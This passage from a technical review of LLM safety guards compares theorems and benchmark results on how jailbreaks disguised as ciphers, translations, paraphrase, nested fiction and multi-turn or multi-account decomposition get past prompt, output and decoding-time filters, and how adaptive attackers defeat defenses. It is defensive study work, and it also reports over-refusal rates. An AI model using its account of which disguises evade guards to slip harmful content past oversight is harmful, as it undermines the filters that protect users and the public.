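The hidden content can do harm only if someone solves the puzzle. In the theorem, a "harmfulness oracle" does this. It represents the outside world and can use far more computation than the filter. For outputs, the attack therefore depends on whether the recipient, rather than the model, can use more computation than the filter. A person with a laptop has much less computing power than an AI company but can run it all night on one answer, while a streaming guard usually decides within milliseconds.

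The formal proof uses a puzzle too hard for any real recipient to solve. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle would also work, but it would hide the content only from faster filters. The realistic danger is therefore a puzzle that takes too long for the guard to solve but is still practical for the recipient.

Ball and colleagues compare this theorem with an earlier one by Glukhov and colleagues, in which the recipient and the model had to share knowledge of the disguise. The newer theorem requires no shared secret, because anyone willing to do the computation can recover the content. Blocking strange-looking text wouldn't help, since the answer reads normally. However, the theorem assumes a model that deliberately hides harmful content in its answers, and it doesn't show that an ordinary model would do this when a user asks.

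They conclude that a filter needs about as much computation as the model and access to its internals. The theorems support only part of this. They show that filters with much less computation and no such access can fail in the worst case, but not that filters with both would succeed. Access to the internals could help against hidden prompts, because the model has to recover the request before answering it, and its hidden states might then reveal the request. ADTGuard and value-filtered decoding both read hidden states, but the theorems don't establish whether either would detect a hidden request.

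### Bounded answers, average errors and hostile users

Real models stop at a maximum length, so they can produce only finitely many answers. Any fixed policy then has an exact guard in principle, as the table's last row says, because the guard could store the right verdict for every answer. Amer and colleagues explain that this does not contradict Glukhov and colleagues' theorem, which also covers answers of limited length, because the two results use different kinds of policy. Amer and colleagues' policy is a fixed set of texts, while Glukhov and colleagues' policy depends on what the recipient can decode. The same sentence can be small talk to one reader and a coded message to another, so no verdict based on the sentence alone is right for both.

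Disguised harm is closer to the second kind of policy, so an exact guard for a fixed set of texts might not stop it. Building the exact guard may also be impractical. If the unlimited policy is undecidable, no single method can produce the right guard for every maximum length. The guard for a particular length might still be easy to build, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it is.

The theorems also set no minimum for a guard's average error. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that never misses a forbidden text and blocks a permitted one less than 1% of the time. Some finite collection of texts makes up more than 99% of what the model produces, and the guard passes the permitted texts in this collection and blocks everything else. If the policy is undecidable, the guard is still wrong about infinitely many texts, but its average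 error stays low because the model rarely produces them. Nobody could compile such a list for a real chatbot.

Average performance is a poor guide to attacks, however, because attackers look for the rare texts that the guard gets wrong. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound for the expected loss from each use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that the user is hostile, σ is the probability that a hostile user obtains a forbidden output, and λ is the smallest loss that such an output causes. Suppose that a service handles a million uses, that 0.1% of them are hostile and that 5% of the hostile ones succeed. If we count each harmful output as a loss of 1, the expected total is:

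1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50 harmful outputs

Even if the guard were right in the other 999,950 cases, for an overall error rate of 0.005%, the 50 harmful outputs would remain. A tester who checked 1,000 uses at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any of them. To bring the expected number of harmful outputs below one, the operator would have to reduce the attackers' success rate from 5% to less than 0.1%, or prevent most of the hostile attempts.

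The bound applies to decidable policies too, so it would hold even if every theorem in this section were irrelevant to real guards. Because no guard can enforce an undecidable rule exactly, Amer and colleagues advise against requiring that a system "never" produce a harm defined by its meaning or effect. They recommend stating a tolerated error rate instead, along with the pattern of use and the kind of attacker it assumes.

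No theorem gives a value for σ. It depends partly on the model, which may make mistakes when it writes in a disguise, and partly on the recipient. The proofs assume a recipient who decodes everything perfectly, but a real person may misread the result, lack the right software or give up. These failures reduce σ, probably by different amounts for a cipher, a paraphrase and a translation, so researchers have to measure σ for each one.

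## Benchmark tests with paraphrase, encodings and other languages

Researchers have to measure how often a real guard misses disguised harm, because the theorems don't give a rate. They usually send a fixed set of disguised requests to a model with and without a guard, then count the harmful answers. Most of these tests disguise only the request, but the answer must also be disguised to test directly whether harm can get past a guard in tokens it rates safe.

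### An early test without codes or translations

In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding against few kinds of disguise. They ran six jailbreak methods against five open models. For three of the methods they prepared attacks for 50 harmful requests, and for a fourth they combined each of 77 templates from the internet with two requests. Some methods used a language model to rewrite the request or wrapped it in fiction, which comes close to paraphrase. None used a cipher, another language or a conversation over several turns.

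The guard worked less well on Dolphin, an uncensored model, than on Vicuna. With the guard on, Dolphin still failed to refuse between 24% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the method. The guard strengthens refusals that are already among the model's candidate outputs, and Xu and colleagues had trouble getting Dolphin to refuse at all.

In the same tests on Vicuna, two simpler defenses worked against some disguises but not others. A filter that rejects unnatural text stopped the one method whose prompts end in gibberish but had no effect on the other five. Rewording every request before the model received it cut the gibberish method's success from 100% to 20% but left the fiction-based method at 100%, presumably because a story survives rewording.

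The team didn't report a false positive rate. On a test of ordinary tasks, the guard lowered Vicuna's score from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. The guard could have wrongly refused a few harmless requests without lowering these averages much.

### Guards that track the answer as it develops

Later guards check the answer itself for harm. In *Root Defense Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models can judge the danger of tokens they have already written. Their guard uses this ability at each step to correct a harmful answer instead of refusing. They report that the guard made models safer without slowing them down.

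Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, describe a guard that follows the model's hidden states. They first recorded these states for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions, and calculated a center for each group. While the model writes an answer, the guard computes a score at every token:

risk = distance from the harmless center − distance from the harmful center

The distances account for how widely each group is spread. A positive score means that the current state is closer to the harmful group. To reduce noise, the guard averages the scores over eight layers of the model and the last eight tokens, then blends the result with its earlier average. If the average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the guard pauses the answer. The model itself then classifies the prompt and the unfinished answer as safe or unsafe. If it classifies them as safe, the guard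 resets the score and lets the answer continue.

The test applied 12 jailbreak methods to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, on four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The methods covered all four kinds of disguise: rewritten requests, ciphers, other languages and one attack over several turns. GPT-4o rated the answers for harm, and only the highest score, 5, counted as a success. The table averages the published success rates over the four models.

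| Type of attack | No guard | Llama Guard 3, prompts only | Qwen3Guard, prompts only | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request rewritten by a language model | 63.5% | 22.5% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Another language | 31.8% | 9.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Nested fiction | 77.8% | 60.3% | 33.5% | 13.8% |
| Cipher | 29.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 14.0% |
| All 12 methods | 64.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 5.3% |

Liu and colleagues report a 95% average defense rate, which is 100% minus the last figure in the table. TrajGuard prevented about 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 52% of those that used a cipher. Llama Guard 3 prevented none of the cipher attacks. However, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard checked only prompts in this comparison, although both can also check answers. The results support checking the answer as well as the prompt, but they don't show that TrajGuard is better than other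 output guards.

Much of TrajGuard's remaining weakness against ciphers was in its second stage. Replacing the model's own verdict with that of a Qwen3Guard model trained on separate examples of the cipher and nested-fiction attacks cut the average success rate of cipher attacks from 14.0% to 6.8%. TrajGuard must have used the hidden states to flag many of the cases that the original judge let through. This is encouraging for an operator who knows which disguise to expect, but the retrained judge had the advantage of learning from the same attack methods.

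The guard also took longer to detect some disguises. On average it intervened after 25 tokens when the attack used another language, 55 when it used a cipher and 86 when it used nested fiction. Without a buffer, the user would already have received those tokens.

TrajGuard's reported false positive rate, "below 1.5%", leaves out the false positives that occurred without a guard. Liu and colleagues measured it only on Vicuna, using 250 harmless but sensitive prompts from XSTest and 200 ordinary instructions. Without any guard, the false positive rate on the XSTest prompts was already 37.0%, presumably because Vicuna refused so many of them. TrajGuard added 1.5 percentage points, or about four prompts, while Qwen3Guard added 12.4 points. TrajGuard had no false positives on the ordinary instructions. Users of the model guarded by TrajGuard would still have met a refusal on more than a third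 of the XSTest prompts.

Liu and colleagues also warn that the guard may need new reference data for specialized fields such as biomedicine. That could be a serious limitation, since some of the most dangerous requests involve these fields.

### The same attacks against 13 guard setups

Guard developers each choose which attacks and competing guards to test, which makes their results hard to compare. In their survey of guardrails, Wang and colleagues ran nine attacks against 13 guard setups on Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4o as judge. They reported how many attacks got past the guard and how many produced a harmful answer.

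The share of harmful requests that a guard lets through can be very different from the share that produce harmful answers. In a test of 315 harmful requests in Bengali, Llama Guard let through 95.2% when it checked only prompts, and Prompt Guard, a smaller classifier from Meta, let through all of them. Only 4.4% of the requests produced a harmful answer, the same as with no guard. Someone who looked only at that final rate might credit the guards with stopping attacks that they had missed.

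Three of the setups checked the finished answer together with the prompt. The next table converts their published success rates into numbers of harmful answers and compares the Bengali requests with 1,000 jailbreak prompts that users shared online.

| Guard on the finished answer | Harmful answers to 1,000 shared jailbreak prompts | Harmful answers to 315 Bengali requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 14 |
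| Llama Guard | 61 | 13 |
| WildGuard | 20 | 11 |
| GuardReasoner | 23 | 7 |

WildGuard reduced harmful answers by 74% on the shared prompts but by only 21% on the Bengali ones. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, reduced them by 71% and 50%. This suggests that some output guards do worse when the conversation is in Bengali, but the evidence is weak because it rests on 14 harmful answers and the two sets contain different requests.

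Another attack hid the meaning of a request by splitting it into less suspicious parts. Ten of 100 such requests succeeded without a guard. When a guard checked the output, nine succeeded with Llama Guard, six with WildGuard and three with GuardReasoner. The comparison included attacks over several turns but no encodings.

Checking the answer also reduced false alarms. On 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, WildGuard flagged more than 10% when it was given only the prompt and fewer than 5% when it was also given the answer. The highest false-alarm rate among the 13 setups was 22.1%, for a version of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to check a prompt for harmful parts. All three output guards were given the complete answer, so a guard that has to classify text during decoding might do worse.

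### Prompts the guards had not seen

A guard may do well on a public test because its developers trained it on similar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research and avoided openly harmful words, which is a form of paraphrase. Every prompt was a single message in English, and Young gave the guards no answers to check.

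The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard that judges complete texts classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it was much less accurate on the public prompts.

These figures exaggerate the drop for some guards, because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the 145 new ones. Guards usually let harmless prompts through, which raises their accuracy. If we assume that each guard let all ten through, Qwen3Guard's detection rate on harmful prompts falls from about 91% to 29%, so its drop is real. Llama Guard 3's detection rate falls only from about 22% to 19%, although its published accuracy falls from 51.1% to 24.8%. It missed most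 harmful prompts in both sets. These detection rates are approximate, because the paper's counts by source add up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445.

Young suggests that training on public benchmarks may explain the gap, but acknowledges the test can't prove it. The new prompts may also be more ambiguous. For example, a request that mentions a security audit may come from an auditor, and a guard that checks only the prompt has little evidence of whether it does. An output guard would have more evidence because it could assess how specific and usable the answer was.

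Qwen3Guard misclassified 8.8% of the harmless prompts, so its high score on public prompts also came at some cost to ordinary users.

Two of the guards sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and 11.1% of those from Granite Guardian 3.2. These answers do no harm if the software never shows them to the user, but the operator still doesn't get a verdict. These failures show how the text under review can influence a guard built from a general language model.

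### Requests in other languages

Translation can weaken both a model's own refusals and the guard. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) first tested refusals. They gave six models 720 harmful requests from two public collections in ten languages, including English, Spanish, Swahili and Telugu. GPT-4o judged the answers, and native speakers of nine of the languages labeled samples to check its judgments.

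On the 200 plain requests from HarmBench, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 6.0% of the time in English and 54.0% in Bengali. The two commercial models' rates varied much less across the ten languages, from 3.0% to 8.0% for GPT-4o and from 1.5% to 6.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The pattern changed when the researchers also put the requests into formal logical notation, a kind of encoding. Llama's unsafe rate rose to 74.0% in English but fell to 30.5% in Bengali. Atil and colleagues suggest that models interpret unusual requests better in languages they know well. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to about 60% of the encoded requests in both English and Bengali. A stronger model may therefore resist translation alone but still be vulnerable when an attacker combines translation with another method.

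They also tried two defenses. The first, a prompt asking the model to verify its own answer, cut GPT-4o's unsafe rate on encoded requests by 67% in English and 75% in Bengali. With weaker models, the prompt sometimes raised the unsafe rate. Qwen2.5 7B's rate on plain English requests, for example, rose from 11.5% to about 27.5%.

The other defense was a small classifier that scored finished answers. The team trained it only on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests, then tested it on answers to both jailbreak methods and on other models' answers to plain requests. On answers to the encoded requests, the best version caught 99% of the unsafe ones, and 78% of its flags were correct. On other models' answers to plain requests, the best version caught 89% of the unsafe ones, but only 55% of its flags were correct. The classifier's labels also counted unintelligible answers as unsafe, so part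 of its success may come from catching text that nobody could use.

In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) tested guards on English prompts machine-translated into nine languages, including Thai, Khmer and Burmese. The test contained about 97,000 harmful prompts and 169,000 harmless ones. No model answered the prompts, so the results show only whether the guards recognized harmful requests.

Llama Guard 3 8B caught 58.8% of the plain harmful prompts in English and 49.6% in the other languages. The rate for OpenAI's moderation service fell further, from 59.7% to 29.4%. On jailbreak prompts in all ten languages, Llama Guard caught 41.0% and OpenAI's service caught 21.9%. Those prompts came from different sources and used ciphers, role-play and other techniques, so language explains only part of the drop from plain to jailbreak prompts.

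SEALGuard is a multilingual language model trained further as a guard. It caught 97.2% of the harmful prompts, compared with 15.1% for the same model before that training. Of the prompts it flagged, 98.9% were harmful, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.6%. Shan and Yang trained it on 5% of their own benchmark and kept all translations of a prompt in the same part of the data, so it was not trained on translations of the test prompts. But the harmless prompts all came from one collection of ordinary instructions and the harmful ones from others. The guard may have learned partly to recognize the collections, which would make the test easier than real use.

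Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, argue that existing detectors tend to group jailbreak prompts by language instead of by intent. To train their own detector, MLJailDe, they translated English prompts into other languages and back, and kept the translations that preserved the prompt's meaning and effect. Training then moves jailbreak prompts with similar aims closer together in the detector's internal representation, whatever their language, and moves harmless prompts away from them.

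The data cover 11 languages, with 2,232 harmless and 1,239 jailbreak prompts. The detector reached an F1 score of 98.5%, and averaged 97.1% on languages missing from its training data. This suggests that a guard doesn't need training examples in every language. But success on new languages doesn't show how the detector would handle an unfamiliar cipher. The detector also checks only prompts, so it can't catch harm that first appears in the answer.

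### Refusing and failing to understand

A model may fail to give a harmful answer because it refuses, or because it doesn't understand the request. Many success rates don't distinguish between the two. The difference matters for forecasts because a more capable model may understand requests that an earlier one didn't.

Atil and colleagues had their judge label answers as safe, unsafe or invalid, but reported only the unsafe rates. These appear to be shares of all requests, so an invalid answer lowers the rate as much as a refusal does. Suppose two models each receive 100 translated requests and give ten unsafe answers. The first refuses the remaining 90, while the second refuses 30 and misunderstands 60. Both have an unsafe rate of 10%, but the second complies with a quarter of the requests it understands.

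When Telugu requests were also written in formal notation, Qwen2.5 7B's unsafe rate fell from 47.5% to 19.0%. The same notation raised its rate in English from 11.5% to 80.0%. The notation is unlikely to have made the model more cautious only in Telugu, so the model probably failed to understand many of the Telugu requests in formal notation.

The definition of success also has a large effect on the measured rate. Wang and colleagues found harmful answers to 4.4% of Bengali requests with Llama 3 8B, while Atil and colleagues found 54.0% with the similar Llama 3.1 8B. The studies used different requests and model versions, but they also counted harmful answers differently. Wang and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harm score, whereas Atil and colleagues counted any answer that the judge labeled unsafe. Neither rate can be read as the risk of translation without its definition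 of success.

### Disguised requests and disguised answers

The table shows which disguises each test applied to requests and what its guards or defenses examined.

| Test | Disguises in the requests | Disguises left out | What the guards or defenses examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding, by Xu and colleagues | Rewriting and fiction | Encoding, other languages, several turns | Token probabilities at the start of the answer |
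| TrajGuard, by Liu and colleagues | All four kinds | None | Hidden states and text during the answer |
| Guardrail survey, by Wang and colleagues | Hidden wording, Bengali, several turns | Encoding | The prompt, or the prompt and finished answer |
| Young | Professional wording | Other languages, several turns; no separate result for encoding | The prompt |
| SEALGuard, by Shan and Yang | Fiction, encoding, nine other languages | Several turns | The prompt |
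| Atil and colleagues | Formal notation, nine other languages | Paraphrase, several turns | The model's own answer, or a finished answer |

None of these six tests isolates the effect of disguising the answer. TrajGuard's cipher test comes closest because, as Jiang and colleagues note, this type of attack can put the answer in cipher as well as the request. But Liu and colleagues report a single success rate for the test, which doesn't separate encoded answers from plain ones. GPT-4o rated the harm, so the count may also leave out encoded answers that it couldn't interpret.

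The language tests also provide some evidence. Atil and colleagues' classifier scored answers in ten languages, and three guards in the survey checked the answers to Bengali requests. Neither study compared a guard's ratings of the same harmful answer in English and in translation, so if a guard does worse in one language, the cause could be the language, the subject of the answer or the quality of the model's writing.

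A direct test would take a set of harmful answers in plain words and rewrite each one as a paraphrase, in each encoding and in each other language. People or software acting as the recipient would check that the content was still usable. The guard would then score every version token by token, as it does in normal use. Researchers would also need harmless answers in the same ciphers and languages, because a guard that blocks all encoded text would otherwise look perfect. The test would give a detection rate and a false positive rate for each form.

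The earlier calculation had to assume values for those rates, and TrajGuard's cipher result gives a rough idea of how much they matter. In that calculation, one prompt made 90% of answers disguised harm. If a guard caught all plain harm and 52% of disguised answers on that prompt, stopping would leave harm at about 43%, and filtering would leave it at about 90%. These figures are only an illustration, because the 52% comes from a mixture of answers.

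### What a fixed test set can't show

If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who invents a new cipher.

Averages over attack methods can also understate the risk, because an attacker can try several methods on the same request. With TrajGuard on Llama 2, the average success rate over the 12 methods was 2%. If the methods succeeded independently, at least one would work on about 26% of requests. On Mistral, where the average was 10%, the figure would be about 72%. These figures would be lower if the methods tended to succeed on the same requests, which they may. Even with complete overlap, the combined success rate would equal that of the most successful method, which was 10% on Llama 2 and 19% on Mistral.

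A fixed test set also leaves out adaptive attackers. Xu and colleagues thought that publishing SafeDecoding might lead to attacks designed against it. They proposed choosing the guard's strength and the number of guarded tokens at random, so that attackers couldn't prepare for fixed settings.

Most of the models tested were small open ones, and several date from 2023 or 2024. Newer models may refuse more disguised requests, but they may also be better at writing disguised answers, so an operator would have to repeat the tests on the model it deploys.

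## Tests over several turns and with attackers who adapt

Most of the benchmark tests so far sent one request and judged one answer. A real attacker can continue the conversation. They can collect pieces that are harmful only in combination, which exploits a guard's lack of memory, or reword a request until a harmful answer gets through, which exploits the guard's error rate.

### How harm can add up below a threshold

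Suppose a guard scores each answer for harm from 0 to 1 and blocks any answer that reaches 0.5. An attacker could still get five answers that score 0.2 each, which together may contain everything the attacker needs. A guard that added up the scores would reach 0.6 at the third answer and could stop the conversation there.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this failure by three conditions:

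- The conversation as a whole breaks the policy.
- Every turn, scored alone, stays below the threshold for single turns.
- Some score based on the conversation's history would reach the threshold for whole conversations.

Averaging the scores doesn't help. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves that a weighted average of equal scores is always that same score, so five turns at 0.2 average 0.2, and so would fifty. A plain sum has the opposite problem. A harmless conversation that scores 0.02 per turn would reach 0.5 after 25 turns. Corll proposes a compromise:

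score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of suspicious turns + bonuses

The bonuses are for signs such as steadily rising scores. Without them, the five turns at 0.2 score 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65, which is above the example's threshold of 0.5 but below the 0.7 that Corll uses. Because the formula uses the share of suspicious turns, not their number, a single suspicious message at the start of a conversation scores as high as five in a row.

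Corll's software uses fixed text patterns to detect suspicious wording. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. The test was favorable because Corll built nearly all the attacks from sentences in the same categories as the patterns. On two other sets of attacks, which used innocuous wording, the software caught none. Adding up scores works only if individual turns look at least slightly suspicious. If a paraphrased step scores no higher than small talk, the guard has to evaluate the steps together.

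### What the guard has to remember

The simplest memory is the transcript, which the guard can reread at every turn. Mishra and colleagues compared this with their guard's more compact record of how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information has come up, and whether the model is refusing less often.

The test used 750 attack conversations written by people and 222 harmless ones, all with three user turns. Each guard's score was how often it rated a random attack as riskier than a random harmless conversation, so guessing would score 50%. A small version of Qwen3Guard that read the full transcript scored 99.7%, the compact record 91.9% and a small Llama Guard 3 model 69.5%. A transcript can therefore be enough to identify attacks, but only if the guard interprets it well. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections,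 which may have made them easier to tell apart.

Matching the lengths was important. In the collection that supplied the attacks, every gradual attack had three user turns and every other conversation had one, so a guard could have scored perfectly by counting turns.

A guard that remembers earlier turns still needs a risk threshold. *THRD* (2026) describes a risk score that rises as an attack develops. The share of attack conversations in the highest risk band grew from 69.4% at the second turn to 91.9% at the fourth. At the lowest threshold, fewer than 3% of attacks went undetected, but the guard flagged nearly every harmless query. Doubling the threshold reduced false positives to just under 20%, which is still far too many for a public service.

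*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) shows how to set the threshold with a statistical guarantee. The operator collects n attack conversations, marks the first harmful answer in each, and chooses the most lenient threshold that stops at least (n + 1) × γ of the conversations before the user sees that answer, where γ is the desired success rate. With 199 conversations and γ = 95%, the guard has to stop 190. It then has at least a 95% chance of stopping a new attack before the user sees any harmful answer.

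In the main version, the guard judges each finished answer before the user sees it. The guarantee doesn't limit false positives.

The proof assumes that the new conversation comes from the same pool as the ones used to set the threshold. It still holds if attackers adapt during a conversation, as long as attackers in the pool did too. But the 95% figure doesn't apply to someone who later invents a new disguise, or who studies the finished guard and designs an attack against it, because that person is outside the pool.

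A guard that remembers only one conversation also doesn't help if the attacker uses several. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports promising results from monitoring all of a user's queries. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where the provider can't link an attacker's accounts. If harmless users also request the same pieces from new accounts, even an ideal guard can't tell them from attackers, so it can block more attackers only by blocking more harmless users.

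Sun and colleagues prove that when attackers can retry and learn which requests the guard allows, their success rate approaches 100% at any fixed, low false positive rate. They also tested ten policies on 91 harmful tasks. None stopped the attacks without blocking more than 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces or more than 0.5% of unrelated requests. They conclude that a provider needs something besides a better classifier, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

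### Guards that read the conversation

Some existing guards read the dialogue history. Wang and colleagues tested three of them in their survey of guardrails, using Llama 3 8B and a fixed set of 600 multi-turn prompts. The attacks succeeded 22.7% of the time without a guard, 22.3% with Llama Guard, 14.8% with WildGuard and 10.7% with GuardReasoner.

They also used an attack that changed its messages in response to the model's answers. It succeeded on 91% of goals without a guard and on 95% or 96% with each of the three guards. With only 100 goals, the small increase is probably due to chance. The best guard cut the fixed attack's success rate by more than half but didn't measurably reduce the adaptive attack's. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

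### ShallowDefend: deciding before answering

The model being protected has the whole conversation in its input, so developers can also train it to watch for gradual attacks. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this using shallow safety alignment, the tendency of a model's first few tokens to determine whether it refuses. At every turn, the trained model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. This is a change to the model, not a decoding-time guard, though an operator's software could read the decision and act on it.

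They trained the model by reinforcement learning on scripted attack conversations and an equal number of harmless ones. In one version, the reward needs no judge:

reward = 1 if the final decision matches the conversation's known type and the reply isn't empty, and 0 otherwise

The correct decision is "refuse" for a conversation built around a harmful goal and "comply" for a harmless one. In the other version, a classifier judges the reply, and the model may also redirect the user to something safe.

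The table shows results for two open models. The averages cover five sets of multi-turn attacks, including one written by people. XSB, like XSTest, contains harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Model and training | Safe replies, average of five attack sets | Safe replies, attacks written by people | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
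| Llama 3.1 8B, decision reward | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge reward | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, decision reward | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, judge reward | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The best rival methods, trained on the same data, averaged 86.3% on Llama and 85.7% on Qwen. But even the best version in the table gave unsafe replies to about a quarter of the attacks written by people, according to the main judge, which rated 75.2% of the replies safe. Five other judges rated between 78.8% and 88.5% of them safe.

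The trained models also refused many more harmless prompts. Refusals on XSTest roughly doubled on Llama and rose even more on Qwen, and three of the four trained versions refused at least half of the XSB prompts. Ordinary prompts would cause fewer mistaken refusals than these test prompts. On MT-Bench, which scores ordinary conversations out of 10, Llama fell from 6.20 to 5.86 with the decision reward and 5.21 with the judge reward. Qwen improved from 6.08 to 7.36 and 6.96, respectively.

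Further experiments suggest that the models reply safely mainly because of the written decision. When Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be "refuse", even the untrained models replied safely every time. When they trained Llama without the decision line, it did worse than the original model on human-written attacks.

These tests used prerecorded attacks, so the attacker's messages stayed the same whatever the model replied. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers remain an open problem.

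### A layered defense against ten attempts

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how much an attacker gains by trying again. Their defense has two layers. The input layer combines two existing methods: spotlighting, which marks the user's message as data that the model shouldn't take instructions from, and a self-reminder about the model's safety obligations. In the output layer, the same model rereads its finished answer without the rest of the conversation. If it judges the answer harmful, the software sends a refusal instead. Like a decoding-time guard, the output layer has to recognize harm from the text of an answer, although it doesn't act token by token.

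An earlier version applied the input layer only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier rated 116 of 300 harmful prompts as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The final version therefore applies both layers to every request.

For the fixed test, the team sent each of the 300 prompts once. For the adaptive test, another language model had up to ten turns to achieve each harmful goal. After each turn, it received the answer the defense released and a classifier's verdict on whether the attack had succeeded, then revised its next message.

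| Defense | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen2.5 7B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Full input layer, no output layer | 18.3% | Not tested | 6.0% | Not tested |
| Both layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

In the fixed test, adding the output layer reduced the attack success rate from 18.3% to 9.7% on Qwen and from 6.0% to 4.0% on Llama, so it missed about half of the harmful answers that reached it on Qwen and two-thirds on Llama. The team didn't test the output layer alone or run the adaptive attack against the full input layer alone. The closest adaptive comparison is between both layers together and the better of the two input methods. Using both layers reduced the success rate from 56.7% to 45.0%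 on Qwen. On Llama, the drop from 16.3% to 11.7% could be due to chance.

The fixed test was also misleading about which defense to choose. On Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder did about equally well on it, but the adaptive attacker defeated spotlighting nearly twice as often as the self-reminder.

Ten attempts helped the attacker less than ten independent tries would have. With both layers on Qwen, a 9.7% chance per try would give a 64% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, but the observed rate was 45.0%. On Llama, a 4.0% chance per try would give about 34%, but the observed rate was 11.7%. Some goals are probably much harder than others, so an attacker who fails several times is likely to be working on a hard one.

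To find out whether the attacker was learning from the replies, the team repeated the test on 100 goals with Qwen, this time telling the attacker only that each attempt had failed. With both layers on, it achieved 41 goals, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the fixed test. The difference between 41 and 48 could be due to chance, so this attacker gained much more from extra attempts than from reading the replies. A more skilled attacker might benefit more from planning, since Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, found that the organization of a multi-turn attack matters more than its number of queries.

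The two layers raised false refusals on XSTest from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The output layer caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. An output check alone might therefore cause far fewer false refusals, but nobody knows how well it would stop the adaptive attacker.

The attacker had several turns, but the test covered rewording rather than harm that accumulates across answers. The classifier counted a success only when a single answer was harmful, so it would have missed a set of individually harmless answers that were dangerous together. The team also didn't report how many of the successful answers were disguised. Some may have been in plain words that the model failed to recognize as harmful.

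### What fixed and adaptive tests measure

The gap between fixed and adaptive results extends beyond small models with simple defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attackers bypassed twelve published defenses, most of them at rates above 90%. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of the twelve.

Fixed tests are useful because they estimate how a guard handles ordinary misuse. Suppose 1,000 people have a harmful goal, and 990 of them try once while the other ten try up to ten times. At the rates for Qwen with both layers, about 96 of the 990 and four or five of the ten would succeed, so the fixed result predicts most of the successes. The adaptive result matters more when a single success could do great damage, as with instructions for a weapon, because the people most likely to use such instructions are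 also likely to keep trying.

### Do attackers in studies have it too easy?

A provider could object that these attackers get more help than real ones would. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker received a verdict after every attempt and never lost its account, whereas a provider can limit requests and close accounts after repeated violations. Because extra attempts gave the attacker most of its advantage, these measures could prevent many of the successes.

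Attackers may not get around the limits by practicing on another model either. Only 7% of the attacks that worked on the defended Qwen also worked when the team tried them once on Llama with the same defense. This supports the objection, at least for attacks that a small model wrote for one particular target.

However, the study favored the attacker less than it may seem. A person can often judge from an answer whether an attack worked, so the verdict mostly replaced the attacker's own judgment. Hiding the replies made little difference. Ten attempts are also few for someone with several accounts and some free time, and the attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model. Real attackers can use stronger models, work together and share what they find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind gives its testers extra advantages to compensate for the much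 greater effort that a real attacker might make.

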